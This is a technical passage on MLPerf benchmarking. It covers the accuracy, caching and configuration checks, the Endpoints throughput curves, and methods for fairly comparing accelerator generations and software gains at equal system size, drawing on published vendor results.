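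Entrants may use any approved number format that keeps the model above the accuracy floor. The founders allowed this because chips support different formats, and requiring one format would have favoured the chips designed for it. In 2019, the approved formats already ranged from 32 bits down to 4. Entrants may also calibrate the model by running a small, fixed set of examples through it to find the range of values that the lower-precision format must cover. In v6.0, AMD ran Llama 2 70B in FP4 in the offline, server and interactive scenarios.

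Calibration leaves the model's learned parameters unchanged, apart from rounding. Retraining changes them and can recover accuracy lost to a coarse format. The closed division bans both retraining and pruning, the removal of parameters, so that all results come from the same parameters. The founders also worried that loose rules would put companies with less machine-learning expertise at a disadvantage. Their trials showed that most models could run in 8 bits within the 1% allowance without retraining. The exceptions were two small models for phones, which MLPerf retrained itself. It gave every entrant the same 8-bit versions and loosened their accuracy targets.

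MLPerf's accuracy rules affect what a speed-up between chip generations means. If a new chip runs a model in 4 bits and the old one needed 8, MLPerf counts the whole gain as long as accuracy holds. That is fair to a buyer who can use 4 bits, but less informative for one whose model doesn't tolerate that format. Accuracy checks based on overlap in wording are also a coarse test of whether a chatbot has got worse.

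The GPT-OSS 120B test needs extra checks because it measures speed and accuracy on different material. MLCommons (2026) times the model at low reasoning effort on summaries of health articles, with prompts of about 5,000 tokens and replies of about 1,250. It measures accuracy at high effort on mathematics, science and programming problems, with minimum scores of 82.92%, 74.95% and 84.68% respectively. A submitter could therefore pass the accuracy test and then use a faster, less accurate configuration for the timed test. To prevent this, TEST07 has the system answer the science questions in its timed configuration, and TEST09 requires the average length of the timed replies to be within 10% of the reference. TEST07 leaves out the mathematics and programming problems because running all three sets would take too many resources.

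### Caching and other shortcuts

Real services often store answers to common requests. Google Translate, for example, reuses its translation of "I love you". MLPerf bans this in its inference tests because the benefit depends on how often users repeat requests, which varies widely between applications. The test data sets are also small enough that a large system could memorise them completely and look up answers instead of running the model.

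LoadGen picks samples at random and can pick the same one twice, so a hidden cache of answers would raise the score. To detect caching, the validation software described by Reddi and colleagues runs the system first on unique samples and then on repeated ones. If the second run is much faster, the system is probably reusing answers. Another check replaces the standard data set with a new one to show whether speed or quality changes.

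LoadGen normally generates requests from a fixed random seed, so submitters could also tune a system to the requests' exact order and timing. The rules forbid this, and a further check reruns the test with different seeds. A fourth check compares randomly selected answers from the timed run with the system's answers in the accuracy run.

Reviewers found about 40 problems in the roughly 180 closed-division results submitted to the first round, and MLPerf published 166 of the results. The problems included accuracy below the required minimum, latency above the limit and runs with too few requests. Software caught many of these problems, some of which came from misreading the rules.

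The ban on retraining covers speculative decoding too. In the DeepSeek-R1 interactive scenario, every entrant must use the guessing component that DeepSeek published with the model. Entrants may not train this component further, store its parameters at lower precision or manipulate how often the main model accepts the component's guesses.

### The tests in v6.0 and v6.1

Inference v6.0 added or extended these data-centre tests:

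| Test | Task | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Summarising and reasoning | Offline, server, interactive |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics, science and programming | Offline, server, interactive (new) |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Interpreting images together with text | Offline, server |
| Wan 2.2 | Making video from a written description | Offline, single stream |
| DLRMv3 | Recommending items to users | Offline, server |

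The round also added a test for "edge" systems, which are smaller machines outside data centres. It uses YOLOv11, a model that finds objects in images. Kanter reported that Llama 2 70B, one of the older tests, attracted the most entries, as many as 24.

Wan 2.2 is the only one of these tests with a single-stream score. NVIDIA's results were 21 seconds for a video generated on its own and one video every 17 seconds offline. If both figures come from the same system, processing requests together (batching) raised output by only about a quarter. Language models gain much more from batching, so a latency limit would probably reduce throughput less on this test than on a chatbot test.

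MLCommons published Inference v6.1 on 17 September 2026 with two new tests. One covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model to write the answer. The score depends on the search stage as well as the model, so it is a less pure measure of the accelerator. The other test runs an AI agent on an edge machine. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps and uses other software along the way.

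The round also kept existing tests, including DeepSeek-R1. AMD took first place on that test in both the offline and server scenarios with a cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs, according to the Hungarian site HardverFokusz (2026). NVIDIA's largest entries had 288 GPUs. The rankings use total throughput, so AMD's lead does not show that its chip is faster. NVIDIA also entered Vera Rubin for the first time, in the preview category, according to the German site ComputerBase (2026).

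### MLPerf Endpoints

An inference score describes a system at one or two fixed limits. MLCommons built a separate benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, to show how systems perform at other limits, which a company that runs a chatbot may want to know. It released a demonstration version in March 2026, and results for v1.0 followed in November.

In the older design, the load generator and the model server run together on one machine. The Endpoints client instead sends requests to a web address, as an ordinary application would, so it can test a rented cloud service in the same way as a company's own servers. According to MLCommons (2026), a submitter builds up a result from runs at different levels of concurrency, the number of requests held open at once. Each run keeps the concurrency fixed and records total throughput, time to first token (TTFT), response time and interactivity, which is the number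 of tokens per second that each user receives. The submitter may change the batch settings between runs.

The results form a curve of throughput against interactivity. At low concurrency, each user gets fast replies but the system is mostly idle. As concurrency rises, replies slow down and throughput climbs until the system reaches capacity. A buyer can choose the response speed an application needs and compare each system's throughput at that speed.

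MLCommons draws these curves as steps instead of joining the measured points with sloping lines. Suppose a system delivers 100,000 tokens per second in total at 20 tokens per second per user, and 40,000 at 60 per user. At 40 per user, the step curve shows 40,000, because a system that gives each user 60 tokens per second also meets a requirement of 40. A straight line between the points would give 70,000, which nobody has measured. The step method is cautious, but it penalises submitters who measure few points.

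NVIDIA's comparison of Vera Rubin and GB300 on Kimi K3, a large open model, sets a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. The Vera Rubin point is at 50.4, while the GB300 point is at 56.2. The GB300 could probably have served more users at 50, so the comparison may somewhat overstate Vera Rubin's advantage. The comparison also reports interactivity as an average and time to first token (TTFT) at the 90th percentile. Both are less strict than the 99th-percentile limits in MLPerf Inference, so the two benchmarks' response times are not directly comparable.

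The workload in v1.0 consists of agents that write software or carry out business procedures. In sessions with more than 10 model responses, the median context (all the text the model must take into account) grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, according to NVIDIA (2026). To avoid reprocessing all of that text at every step, NVIDIA's entries use prefix caching, which keeps the intermediate calculations for text the model has already read. MLPerf Inference has traditionally banned reusing such calculations between requests, but Endpoints allows it, so part of an Endpoints score reflects how well the software manages stored context.

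Agents are also hard to time fairly because they take different numbers of steps. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) measured several agent applications and found that, in the most uneven one, the slowest 5% of requests took at least 6.6 times as long as the median. The main cause was agents that had stopped making progress but kept issuing calls. Endpoints limits this problem by checking the agents' tool calls (their instructions to other software) against reference values during the timed runs. Separate runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, test whether the model can still complete whole tasks when the system serves it at speed.

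Agents may not need fast responses. *Human-Less LLM Serving (2026)* argues that latency limits exist because designers assume a person is waiting. It finds that these limits reduce throughput more as the context gets longer, so agents lose the most. On this view, the offline rate is the right measure for agents that work unattended. But a programmer may well be waiting for an agent that has to produce 300 responses in sequence, and then every delay adds to the total. Readers can use the high-throughput end of the Endpoints curve for background work and the high-interactivity end for urgent work.

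Submitters can add Endpoints results at any time, not just in twice-yearly rounds. A new result may therefore appear as provisional, meaning that it could still change until peer review is complete and MLCommons has verified it. In the Kimi K3 comparison, which NVIDIA uses to report a more than tenfold gain in throughput per kilowatt, the GB300 result is verified and the Vera Rubin result is provisional. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) notes this difference in the small print under the chart.

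MLCommons also does not verify every figure that a company publishes with its result. In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave published a verified Endpoints v0.7 result of 441,740 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1. It also gave a rate of 6,496 tokens per second per GPU, which it had to label unverified.

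## Comparing accelerator generations at equal system size

An MLPerf score measures the performance of a whole system, which may have 8 accelerators or more than 10,000. To find out how much a new generation of chips improves on the last, an analyst needs to compare two entries that are as similar as the results table allows in everything but the chip. Matching the number of accelerators matters most, because speed does not rise in proportion to it.

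### How to choose a pair

1. Pick one test and take both results from the same round. If no such pair exists, check MLCommons' compatibility table, which lists the versions of each test that readers may compare.
2. Check that both entries are in the closed division.
3. For inference, check that both scores come from the same scenario.
4. Match the number of accelerators exactly.
5. Note the availability category and the submitter of each entry. A difference here does not rule the pair out, but the write-up should mention it.
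6. For training, divide the older system's time by the newer system's time. For inference, divide the newer rate by the older one. Then check that the gap is larger than the noise for that test.

The division in which a result is submitted can affect training time more than the chip does. In the statements MLCommons published with Training v6.0, the server maker HPE describes training Llama 3.1 405B in the open division on a single rack of NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. On the same hardware, training took 475 minutes at first, 158 after HPE shortened the warm-up, and 50 after it also reduced the batch size. An analyst who ignored the division could mistake the speedup for a nearly tenfold improvement in chips.

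Differences between submitters affect results less, but enough to distort a close comparison. CoreWeave trained Llama 3.1 8B on 64 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in 16.54 minutes, which it says was 9.7% faster than the next-fastest submitter with the same setup. The best comparisons therefore use two results from one company that had good reason to tune both systems well.

MLCommons bases its chip count on the devices that carry out the most operations, so the count for a GB300 NVL72 rack includes its 72 GPUs but not its 36 CPUs. Some submitters choose a system size that makes comparisons easier. Quanta Cloud Technology used only 64 of a rack's 72 GPUs in v6.0, partly so that readers could compare the result with clusters of 8-GPU servers.

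Many companies quote performance per chip, which is not an official MLPerf score. The official score is the time to train or, in most inference scenarios, a rate for the whole system. Under MLCommons' messaging guidelines, anything calculated from these is a derived metric. A company may publish one if it explains the basis in both the text and a footnote, but it may not present the figure as official or verified. The same rules apply to an average over several tests. The guidelines also forbid comparing an MLPerf result with a result from any other benchmark.

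When two systems have the same number of chips, the ratio of their times gives the ratio of performance per chip, so the result doesn't depend on the analyst's method. If the chip counts differ, dividing by them assumes that doubling the chips doubles the speed. That assumption is usually wrong, sometimes by a wide margin.

### From Hopper to Blackwell

Training v5.0 contains a pair of results that meets every condition. NVIDIA reports that on Llama 3.1 405B, 512 of its Hopper-generation GPUs took 269.12 minutes and 512 GPUs of the next generation, Blackwell, took 121.09 minutes. Both results are verified and in the closed division. Blackwell was 2.22 times as fast, a much larger difference than the 6% to 7% that chance could explain on this test.

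NVIDIA also published three smaller comparisons:

| Test | GPUs | Hopper (minutes) | Blackwell (minutes) | Speed-up | Round of the Hopper result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 512 | 269.12 | 121.09 | 2.22 | v5.0 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | 8 | 27.93 | 11.14 | 2.51 | v4.1 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 8 | 33.97 | 12.86 | 2.64 | v4.1 |
| R-GAT | 8 | 11.18 | 4.97 | 2.25 | v4.1 |

The 8-GPU comparisons are weaker evidence because the Hopper times come from the previous round. The Blackwell systems ran newer software, so the ratios probably overstate the difference between the chips.

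The measured speedup also depends on which Hopper chip is the baseline. The 8-GPU comparisons use the H100, the original Hopper model. In June 2025, NVIDIA also reran Llama 2 70B LoRA on Blackwell and on the H200, a later Hopper model with more memory. Eight H200s took 21.84 minutes and eight Blackwell GPUs took 10.34, a ratio of 2.11, which is smaller than the official 2.51. Neither rerun is verified, but both date from the same month.

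Hopper products differ in training speed even when the number of GPUs is the same. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, ran Llama 2 70B LoRA on clusters of 16, 32 and 64 GPUs. It found that the GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to a CPU, took 30% to 35% longer than the H200. KRAI attributes most of the difference to power, since the GH200s drew about 510 watts during training and the H200s about 700. A comparison of Blackwell with Hopper therefore needs to name the exact products, and the best version of Hopper is the preferable baseline if the aim is to isolate what the new generation added.

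### Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin

Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300, is a revision of Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports a gain of up to 1.6 times over the GB200 at the same scale. This is the best result from several tests. NVIDIA's technical account of the round lists both v5.1 and v6.0 entries as sources for its comparison, so newer software may account for part of the gain.

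A rough check on Llama 3.1 405B gives a lower figure. In v5.1, NVIDIA took 10 minutes with 5,120 Blackwell GPUs. In v6.0, CoreWeave took 9.77 minutes with 4,096 GB300s. That is 51,200 chip-minutes for the older chip and about 40,000 for the newer one, a ratio of 1.28. CoreWeave's smaller cluster and later software should both have helped it, so the GB300's own advantage on this test was probably below 1.3, although the two companies' networks and tuning also differed.

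For Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell Ultra, the evidence is better. NVIDIA compared it with the GB300 on all seven tests in Training v6.1, with equal numbers of GPUs and both results from the same round:

| Test | Type of model | GPUs in each system | Speed-up over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture-of-experts | 1,024 | 1.94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Mixture-of-experts | 64 | 1.6 |
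| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense language model | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Dense language model | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Mixture-of-experts, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendation | 128 | 1.4 |

The DeepSeek-V3 speedup is 8.03 minutes divided by 4.14 minutes, the times given earlier, and the others are NVIDIA's rounded figures. The headline "up to 2x" comes from the DeepSeek-V3 test alone. The median speedup is 1.5, and no other test exceeds 1.6. A buyer who trains recommendation models or does reinforcement learning could reasonably expect a speedup of 1.4.

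The comparison also covers only one system size per test. DeepSeek-V3 ran on 1,024 GPUs in at least 15 racks, while most of the other tests ran within a single rack. Part of the larger gain on DeepSeek-V3 may therefore come from better communication between racks, which would not affect the single-rack results. Vera Rubin has a result with 256 GPUs, so a GB300 result at that size would help to settle this.

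### The gap in inference

Vera Rubin's first inference results suggest a similar improvement. In Inference v6.1, a system with 72 Vera Rubin GPUs was 95% faster than the GB300, according to HardverFokusz. The figure is best read as an early estimate, because the site does not name the scenario and Vera Rubin was in the preview category and not yet on general sale.

Some published inference comparisons fail the procedure at more than one step. In v5.1, AMD reported that its MI355X produced 2.7 times as many tokens per second as the older MI325X in the server scenario of Llama 2 70B. The MI355X ran in FP4 and the MI325X in FP8, and AMD entered the newer chip's result in the open division. AMD says the entry met all the closed-division rules. If so, the ratio fairly measures what a customer gains from the new chip and format together, but it does not show how much faster the MI355X would be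 in FP8.

System size also distorts inference results, even though inference seems easy to divide among machines. In NVIDIA's v6.0 figures for DeepSeek-R1, a 288-GPU cluster produced about 8,660 tokens per second per GPU offline, 88% of the per-GPU rate NVIDIA reported for a single 72-GPU rack. In the server scenario, the cluster produced about 5,400 per GPU, only 67% of the rack's rate. AMD won the same test in v6.1 with 512 GPUs against NVIDIA's 288, but dividing each result by its GPU count would not fairly compare the chips, because the larger cluster would probably be at a disadvantage per GPU.

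### AMD and Google at equal size

AMD's closest comparison with NVIDIA is in Training v6.0. AMD (2026) reports that its MI355X came within 5% of NVIDIA's B200 on Llama 2 70B LoRA and within 6% on Llama 3.1 8B. Both chips used 4-bit formats. Gaps this small can arise by chance on both tests, so the two chips may be equally fast, or NVIDIA's may be slightly faster.

By v6.0, the B200 was no longer NVIDIA's fastest chip. ASUSTeK, a Taiwanese manufacturer, reports 73.48 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B for a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, though its statement does not give the exact GPU model. AMD's time with eight MI355Xs was 86.84 minutes, 18% longer. A year earlier, in v5.0, AMD's MI325X had matched NVIDIA's H200 on the LoRA test when Blackwell was already in the results. In *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, Genkina concluded from this that AMD was one generation behind.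 In v6.0, AMD was again level with an NVIDIA chip that already had a successor.

Which chip is faster depends partly on the model. HardverFokusz reports that in Inference v6.1, AMD's platform beat the GB200 on the older Llama 2 70B, while the GB300 led on GPT-OSS 120B among both 8-GPU and 72-GPU systems.

AMD reports a 3.5-fold gain on Llama 2 70B LoRA between the MI300X in v5.0 and the MI355X in v6.0. Over that year AMD changed the chip, moved from an 8-bit to a 4-bit format and improved its software, and it credits all three for the gain. The figure is a useful measure of AMD's progress as a supplier, but it doesn't establish how much the hardware improved.

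Google's results are harder to compare with NVIDIA's because the systems differed in size. In Training v6.1, 640 of Google's Ironwood TPUs completed the Qwen3.5 reinforcement-learning test in 18.02 minutes, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). NVIDIA's Vera Rubin took 10.44 minutes with 1,024 GPUs. Vera Rubin was 1.73 times as fast, but it had 1.6 times as many chips. Multiplying chips by minutes gives about 11,530 for Ironwood and 10,690 for Vera Rubin, so Ironwood's total was about 8% higher.

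That 8% probably understates Vera Rubin's lead per chip, because larger clusters usually lose more time to coordination. A Vera Rubin system with 640 GPUs would have taken longer than 10.44 minutes but most likely used fewer chip-minutes in total. When there are no results from systems of equal size, an analyst can often tell which way the size difference biases the comparison, even without knowing by how much.

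Outside MLPerf, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared Ironwood with Blackwell by running Qwen3.5 397B in FP8 at 20 tokens per second per user. Ironwood produced 9,364 tokens per second per chip, the B200 8,903 and the B300 8,925, as Bu Shuqing reports on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Ironwood's 5% lead depends on the format. Ironwood has no native FP4 support, so NVIDIA's chips keep an advantage for users who can run their model in 4 bits.

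### Why the gain varies by workload

A new chip rarely speeds up every part of a job equally. If a share f of the old running time gets no faster, and the rest gets faster by a factor s, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − f) ÷ s + f)

If a new generation doubles the speed of everything it improves, but work that took 3% of the old running time gets no faster, the whole job runs 1.94 times as fast. This matches Vera Rubin's result on DeepSeek-V3. If that share is 40%, the speed-up is only 1.43, close to the results for recommendation and reinforcement learning. The real shares are unknown, but differences in them could produce speed-ups from 1.4 to 1.94 on the same chip.

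Larger GPU memory can eliminate some computation and communication. The parameters of Llama 2 70B fit on a single Blackwell GPU, but Hopper users had to spread the model over several GPUs, which had to exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA gives this as one reason for the 2.51-fold gain on the LoRA test. NVIDIA also says the GB300's larger memory let engineers split the model among fewer GPUs and keep intermediate results that they would otherwise have had to discard and recalculate. Models that already fit comfortably on the older chip don't benefit from the extra memory in this way.

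The number format matters in a similar way. SemiAnalysis found almost no difference between the B200 and the B300 in FP8 (8,903 and 8,925 tokens per second), but NVIDIA reports training speedups of up to 1.6x for systems with the B300. NVIDIA lists faster 4-bit arithmetic among the chip's main improvements, along with more memory and a higher power limit. The two comparisons differ in workload as well as format, so they only suggest that the format explains the gap. Still, a gain measured in 4 bits may not carry over to a model that needs 8 bits.

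Faster communication between GPUs helps explain the large gain on DeepSeek-V3, whose experts are spread over many GPUs that constantly exchange tokens. Vera Rubin's links within a rack carry 3,600 gigabytes per second per GPU, twice Blackwell's 1,800. But the type of model alone is a poor predictor of the gain, since GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3.5 are also mixture-of-experts models and gained 1.6x and 1.4x.

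The Qwen3.5 test is unusual because it combines inference and training. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers (the inference step), receives scores for them and learns from the scores. Much of the result depends on how well the submitter balances generation and learning. Google ran code generation and learning at the same time, and the chips that did the learning spent less than 3% of the time waiting. Comparing systems of equal size on this test therefore measures the submitter's scheduling as well as the chips.

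Some models suit a particular chip better than others. Google's recent TPUs multiply numbers in grids of 256 by 256, but GPT-OSS 120B works on pieces only 64 numbers wide in its attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another. The TPU fills the rest of the grid with zeros and does useless arithmetic on them. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* argues that this model might therefore make TPUs look weak, and recommends tests with models whose pieces are 128 or 256 wide. Google has an obvious interest in the choice of model, but the mismatch is real. The low speed is relevant to a customer who wants to run GPT-OSS 120B, but it would be misleading as evidence about the general progress of TPUs.

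### When the sizes differ

Comparing systems of very different sizes can give a misleading picture of their chips. In Training v6.0, NVIDIA's fastest Llama 3.1 8B entry took 4.46 minutes with 1,024 GPUs, while AMD's server took 86.84 minutes with eight, so NVIDIA's system was 19 times as fast. The usual correction is to compare accelerator-minutes, the number of accelerators multiplied by the time to train in minutes. NVIDIA used 4,567 and AMD 695, which makes AMD's chips look 6.6 times as efficient. At comparable system sizes, AMD's chip was slightly slower than NVIDIA's B200, so training time alone greatly exaggerated NVIDIA's advantage and accelerator-minutes wrongly favored AMD.

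Accelerator-minutes are still useful for measuring how much a system loses as it grows. If adding chips worked perfectly, twice as many would take half the time and the product would stay the same. Any increase is the cost of the larger size. Scaling efficiency expresses this as a percentage:

scaling efficiency = (old time ÷ new time) ÷ (new chip count ÷ old chip count)

The result is the same as dividing the smaller system's accelerator-minutes by the larger system's. CoreWeave's three DeepSeek-V3 entries in v6.0 suit the calculation well, because one company ran the same test on the same type of GPU in the same round:

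| GB300 GPUs | Time (minutes) | Accelerator-minutes | Efficiency of the last doubling | Efficiency compared with 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,346 | – | 100% |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,657 | 90% | 90% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,548 | 76% | 69% |

Four times as many GPUs made training 2.74 times as fast. With perfect scaling, the largest cluster would have finished in 1.39 minutes. CoreWeave's own times show diminishing returns, since the first 2,048 extra GPUs saved 2.45 minutes and the next 4,096 saved 1.07. Yet CoreWeave calls this "near-linear scaling efficiency" in its statement to MLCommons, and tells customers in its blog post that they can speed up training without diminishing returns from communication bottlenecks. Even if the times for the smallest and largest clusters were each wrong by 5% in the direction most favourable to CoreWeave's claim, the efficiency would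 be only 76%.

CoreWeave's 8,192-GPU GB300 run is a bad baseline for judging a chip, though someone who needs a model quickly may be happy to use 46% more GPU time to get it. That run used 16,548 accelerator-minutes, while Vera Rubin's 1,024-GPU run used 4,239. The ratio gives Vera Rubin a 3.9-fold advantage, twice the 1.94-fold advantage from the equal-size pair. Comparing only the run times makes the older GB300 look twice as fast as Vera Rubin.

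CoreWeave's claim about Llama 3.1 405B also compares systems of different sizes. CoreWeave reports that its training time fell from 27.33 minutes in v5.0 to 9.77 in v6.0, a 2.8-fold improvement. In a blog post, the company says the gain "didn't come from adding more GPUs" and credits software. But the v5.0 system had 2,496 GPUs, according to NVIDIA, and the v6.0 system had 4,096. Accelerator-minutes fell from about 68,200 to 40,000, so the improvement per GPU was about 1.7-fold. CoreWeave had also moved from the GB200 to the GB300, so the per-GPU improvement reflects both a newer chip and better software.

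### Why large clusters lose efficiency

In each training step, the GPUs divide the work, exchange results and update the parameters. All of them must finish a step before any can start the next. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) describes how Microsoft's cloud division arranged this process for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GPUs.

GPUs that share the work of one layer of the model must combine their results before any of them can start the next layer, so Azure kept these exchanges inside a rack, where the links are fastest. Groups of GPUs that process different parts of a batch must also combine their proposed changes to the parameters, but they can send the early changes while still calculating the rest. Azure sent this traffic over the network between racks, which carries 100 gigabytes per second per GPU. The GPUs spent only about 20 milliseconds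 of each 1.27-second step waiting for it.

Hiding communication in this way requires enough arithmetic to run at the same time. If a cluster doubles in size and the batch stays the same, each GPU has half as much work per step, but many of the delays stay the same length. NVIDIA notes that the CPU overhead of issuing GPU instructions also matters more as the work per GPU shrinks. Mixture-of-experts models add irregular traffic, because a popular expert can receive tokens from many GPUs at once, and the resulting queue delays every GPU. This may be one reason CoreWeave lost more efficiency on DeepSeek-V3 than submitters had on Llama 3.1 405B in v5.0. On the Llama test, scaling from 512 Blackwell GPUs (121.09 minutes) to CoreWeave's 2,496 (27.33 minutes) was 91% efficient, in line with the 90% that Genkina reports.

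The submitter can instead enlarge the batch to keep every GPU busy, but the model may then need more samples. In the earlier Llama 3.1 8B example, the extra samples alone would limit the efficiency of a doubling to 66%. Separating the two causes in CoreWeave's results would need to start with the log files, which record batch sizes and sample counts.

NVIDIA reports a much better figure for Vera Rubin on DeepSeek-V3. Going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the time from about 16 minutes to 4.14, an efficiency of about 97%. This isn't directly comparable with CoreWeave's figure, even though both companies quadrupled the number of GPUs, because NVIDIA's largest cluster in that comparison was half the size of CoreWeave's smallest. CoreWeave's efficiency fell from 90% in the first doubling to 76% in the second, and Vera Rubin's could fall in the same way beyond 1,024 GPUs. NVIDIA's largest run of the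 round, with 10,240 GPUs, doesn't show whether it would, because that run used GB300s, as Koparkar reports.

A scaling percentage therefore means little without the starting and ending system sizes. Cisco, a network equipment maker, reported 76% to 80% scaling efficiency for a single doubling on language-model tests in v6.0. That is lower than CoreWeave's 90% for its first doubling and about the same as its second. Losses compound, so two doublings at 78% each would give an overall efficiency of 61%.

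### Strong and weak scaling

The highest scaling figure from v6.0, Azure's 99.8%, measures weak scaling, while the percentages above measure strong scaling. Strong scaling is how much faster a larger system finishes the same task. In weak scaling, the work per GPU stays the same, so the total work grows with the cluster, and the measurement shows whether each step still takes the same time.

Azure measured 1.2734 seconds per step on 7,168 GPUs and 1.2712 seconds on 8,192. Steps were slightly shorter on the larger cluster, so the conventional calculation of scaling efficiency would give 100.2%. This is good evidence that the network was stable, but over a narrow range, since the larger cluster had only 14% more GPUs.

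The larger cluster had 14% more GPUs and processed 14% more samples in each step. If the model needed no more samples in total, training time would fall by about an eighth. If the larger batch meant that the model needed 14% more samples, training time would not fall at all. The weak-scaling figure would be about 100% in both cases, so it does not show how much sooner training finished.

A rougher comparison is more informative for time to train. NVIDIA's 5,120 Blackwell GPUs took 10 minutes on Llama 3.1 405B in v5.1, and Azure's 8,192 took 7.07 in v6.0. The cluster was 60% larger and the run 41% faster, which gives a strong-scaling efficiency of 88%. Azure also had seven more months of software improvements to draw on, so the efficiency loss from the larger cluster alone was probably greater than 12%.

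## Separating the accelerator from the software tuned for it

Two systems with the same number of chips can still differ in the quality of their software, so even an equal-size comparison measures hardware and software together. To estimate the software's share, an analyst can find two entries from different rounds with the same test, accelerator model and number of chips, and divide the newer speed by the older one. Because the chips have not changed, most of the gain should come from software.

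### The same chips two rounds running

NVIDIA's GB300 made its inference debut in v5.1 and returned in v6.0 about half a year later. NVIDIA reports these rates per GPU:

| Test and scenario | v5.1 (tokens/s) | v6.0 (tokens/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

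The much-quoted gain of "up to 2.7x" comes from the first row. The newer result is from Nebius, a cloud company, whose *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* lists 64,510 tokens per second on eight GPUs (8,064 per GPU, as in the table) and 575,580 on a full rack of 72 (7,994 per GPU). The full rack better matches NVIDIA's claim about "the same infrastructure" and gives a gain of 2.75x.

Part of that server gain came from higher throughput overall. Nebius' full rack produced 9,360 tokens per second per GPU offline, 1.60 times the debut rate. The rest came from losing less speed to the latency limits. The GB300's server rate rose from 50% of its offline rate in v5.1 to 85% in v6.0. The early software was therefore somewhat slow in general and especially slow under latency limits.

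DeepSeek-R1 was also a new test in v5.1, so engineers had had little time to tune software for either the chip or the model. Llama 3.1 405B, which had joined the inference suite one round earlier, gained much less. An analyst who treated a 2.7-fold gain as the normal pace of software progress would greatly overestimate that pace. A change in number format doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's gain, because NVIDIA already used 4-bit arithmetic extensively in its v5.1 entries.

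NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a further software gain of up to 1.6 times between v6.0 and v6.1, but doesn't name the test. Multiplying 2.77 by 1.6 to get 4.4 is valid only if both figures came from the DeepSeek-R1 server scenario. MLCommons began allowing speculative decoding in two more tests in v6.1, so part of the 1.6 could come from that rule change.

Gains on other hardware were smaller. Intel reported a speedup of up to 1.18 times on its Arc Pro B60 between v5.1 and v6.0, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. Lambda, another cloud company, gained up to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B on a server with eight B200s by upgrading CUDA, NVIDIA's basic software for programming GPUs.

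### Repeat results in training

Training has similar pairs:

| Chip and test | Rounds | Accelerators | Minutes | Gain per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, Llama 3.1 8B | v5.1 to v6.0 | 72 | 14.25 to 11.59 | 1.23 |
| MI355X, Llama 2 70B LoRA | v5.1 to v6.0 | 8 | 10.18 to 8.27 | 1.23 |
| Blackwell, Llama 3.1 405B | v5.0 to v5.1 | 2,496 to 2,560 | 27.33 to 18.79 | 1.42 |

Older chips improved in the same way. NVIDIA reported in June 2024 that 512 H100s trained GPT-3 27% faster than they had a year earlier.

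The second and third rows of the table include a move from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, so their gains reflect more than better code. The first row comes from Lambda's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, which attributes the whole gain to software. That attribution needs checking, because the reference runs for this test at a batch size of 32 needed 17% fewer samples in v6.0 than in October 2025. If Lambda's sample count had fallen by as much, its throughput would have risen by only about 2%.

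AMD's results make this unlikely. AMD reports a 13% improvement on Llama 3.1 8B using the same MI355X chip in the same two rounds. If its sample count had fallen by 17%, the chip would have processed samples about 5% more slowly in v6.0, despite a faster number format and better code. More likely, MLCommons had updated the reference runs before the v5.1 entries were final. The sample counts in the log files would confirm whether this is right.

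### Splitting AMD's 3.5-fold gain

An analyst can separate the chip's contribution from the software's when there are results for both chips running the same code. AMD's 3.5-fold gain on Llama 2 70B LoRA compares the MI300X in v5.0 with the MI355X in v6.0, so it combines hardware and software improvements. The intervening v5.1 round includes both chips, and the MI355X was 2.8 times as fast as the MI300X. AMD says it used the same training code for each, in FP8, and changed only a configuration file.

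The MI355X then improved by a factor of 1.23 between v5.1 and v6.0, through 4-bit arithmetic and better code. Multiplying 2.8 by 1.23 gives 3.4, nearly all of the 3.5. So most of AMD's gain came from the chip. Software added the remaining 2% or so on the MI300X between v5.0 and v5.1, which is too little to distinguish from noise.

The 2.8 figure might still be a little high as a measure of hardware, because AMD's engineers had more reason to tune the shared code for the chip they were launching than for one they had been selling for two years.

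### What else can change between rounds

A product name like GB300 NVL72 identifies the GPU and the rack, but the power limit, cooling, firmware and network outside the rack may all differ between entries. The DeepSeek-R1 pair also had different submitters, NVIDIA for the debut entry and Nebius for the later one.

Products with the same GPU architecture can perform quite differently, as KRAI's tests of Hopper products with different power draws showed. In Training v6.0, Nebius compared the GB300 NVL72 rack with the HGX B300, a conventional server that also uses Blackwell Ultra GPUs. With equal numbers of GPUs, the conventional server took 11% to 12% longer to train two language models and 18% longer to train FLUX.1.

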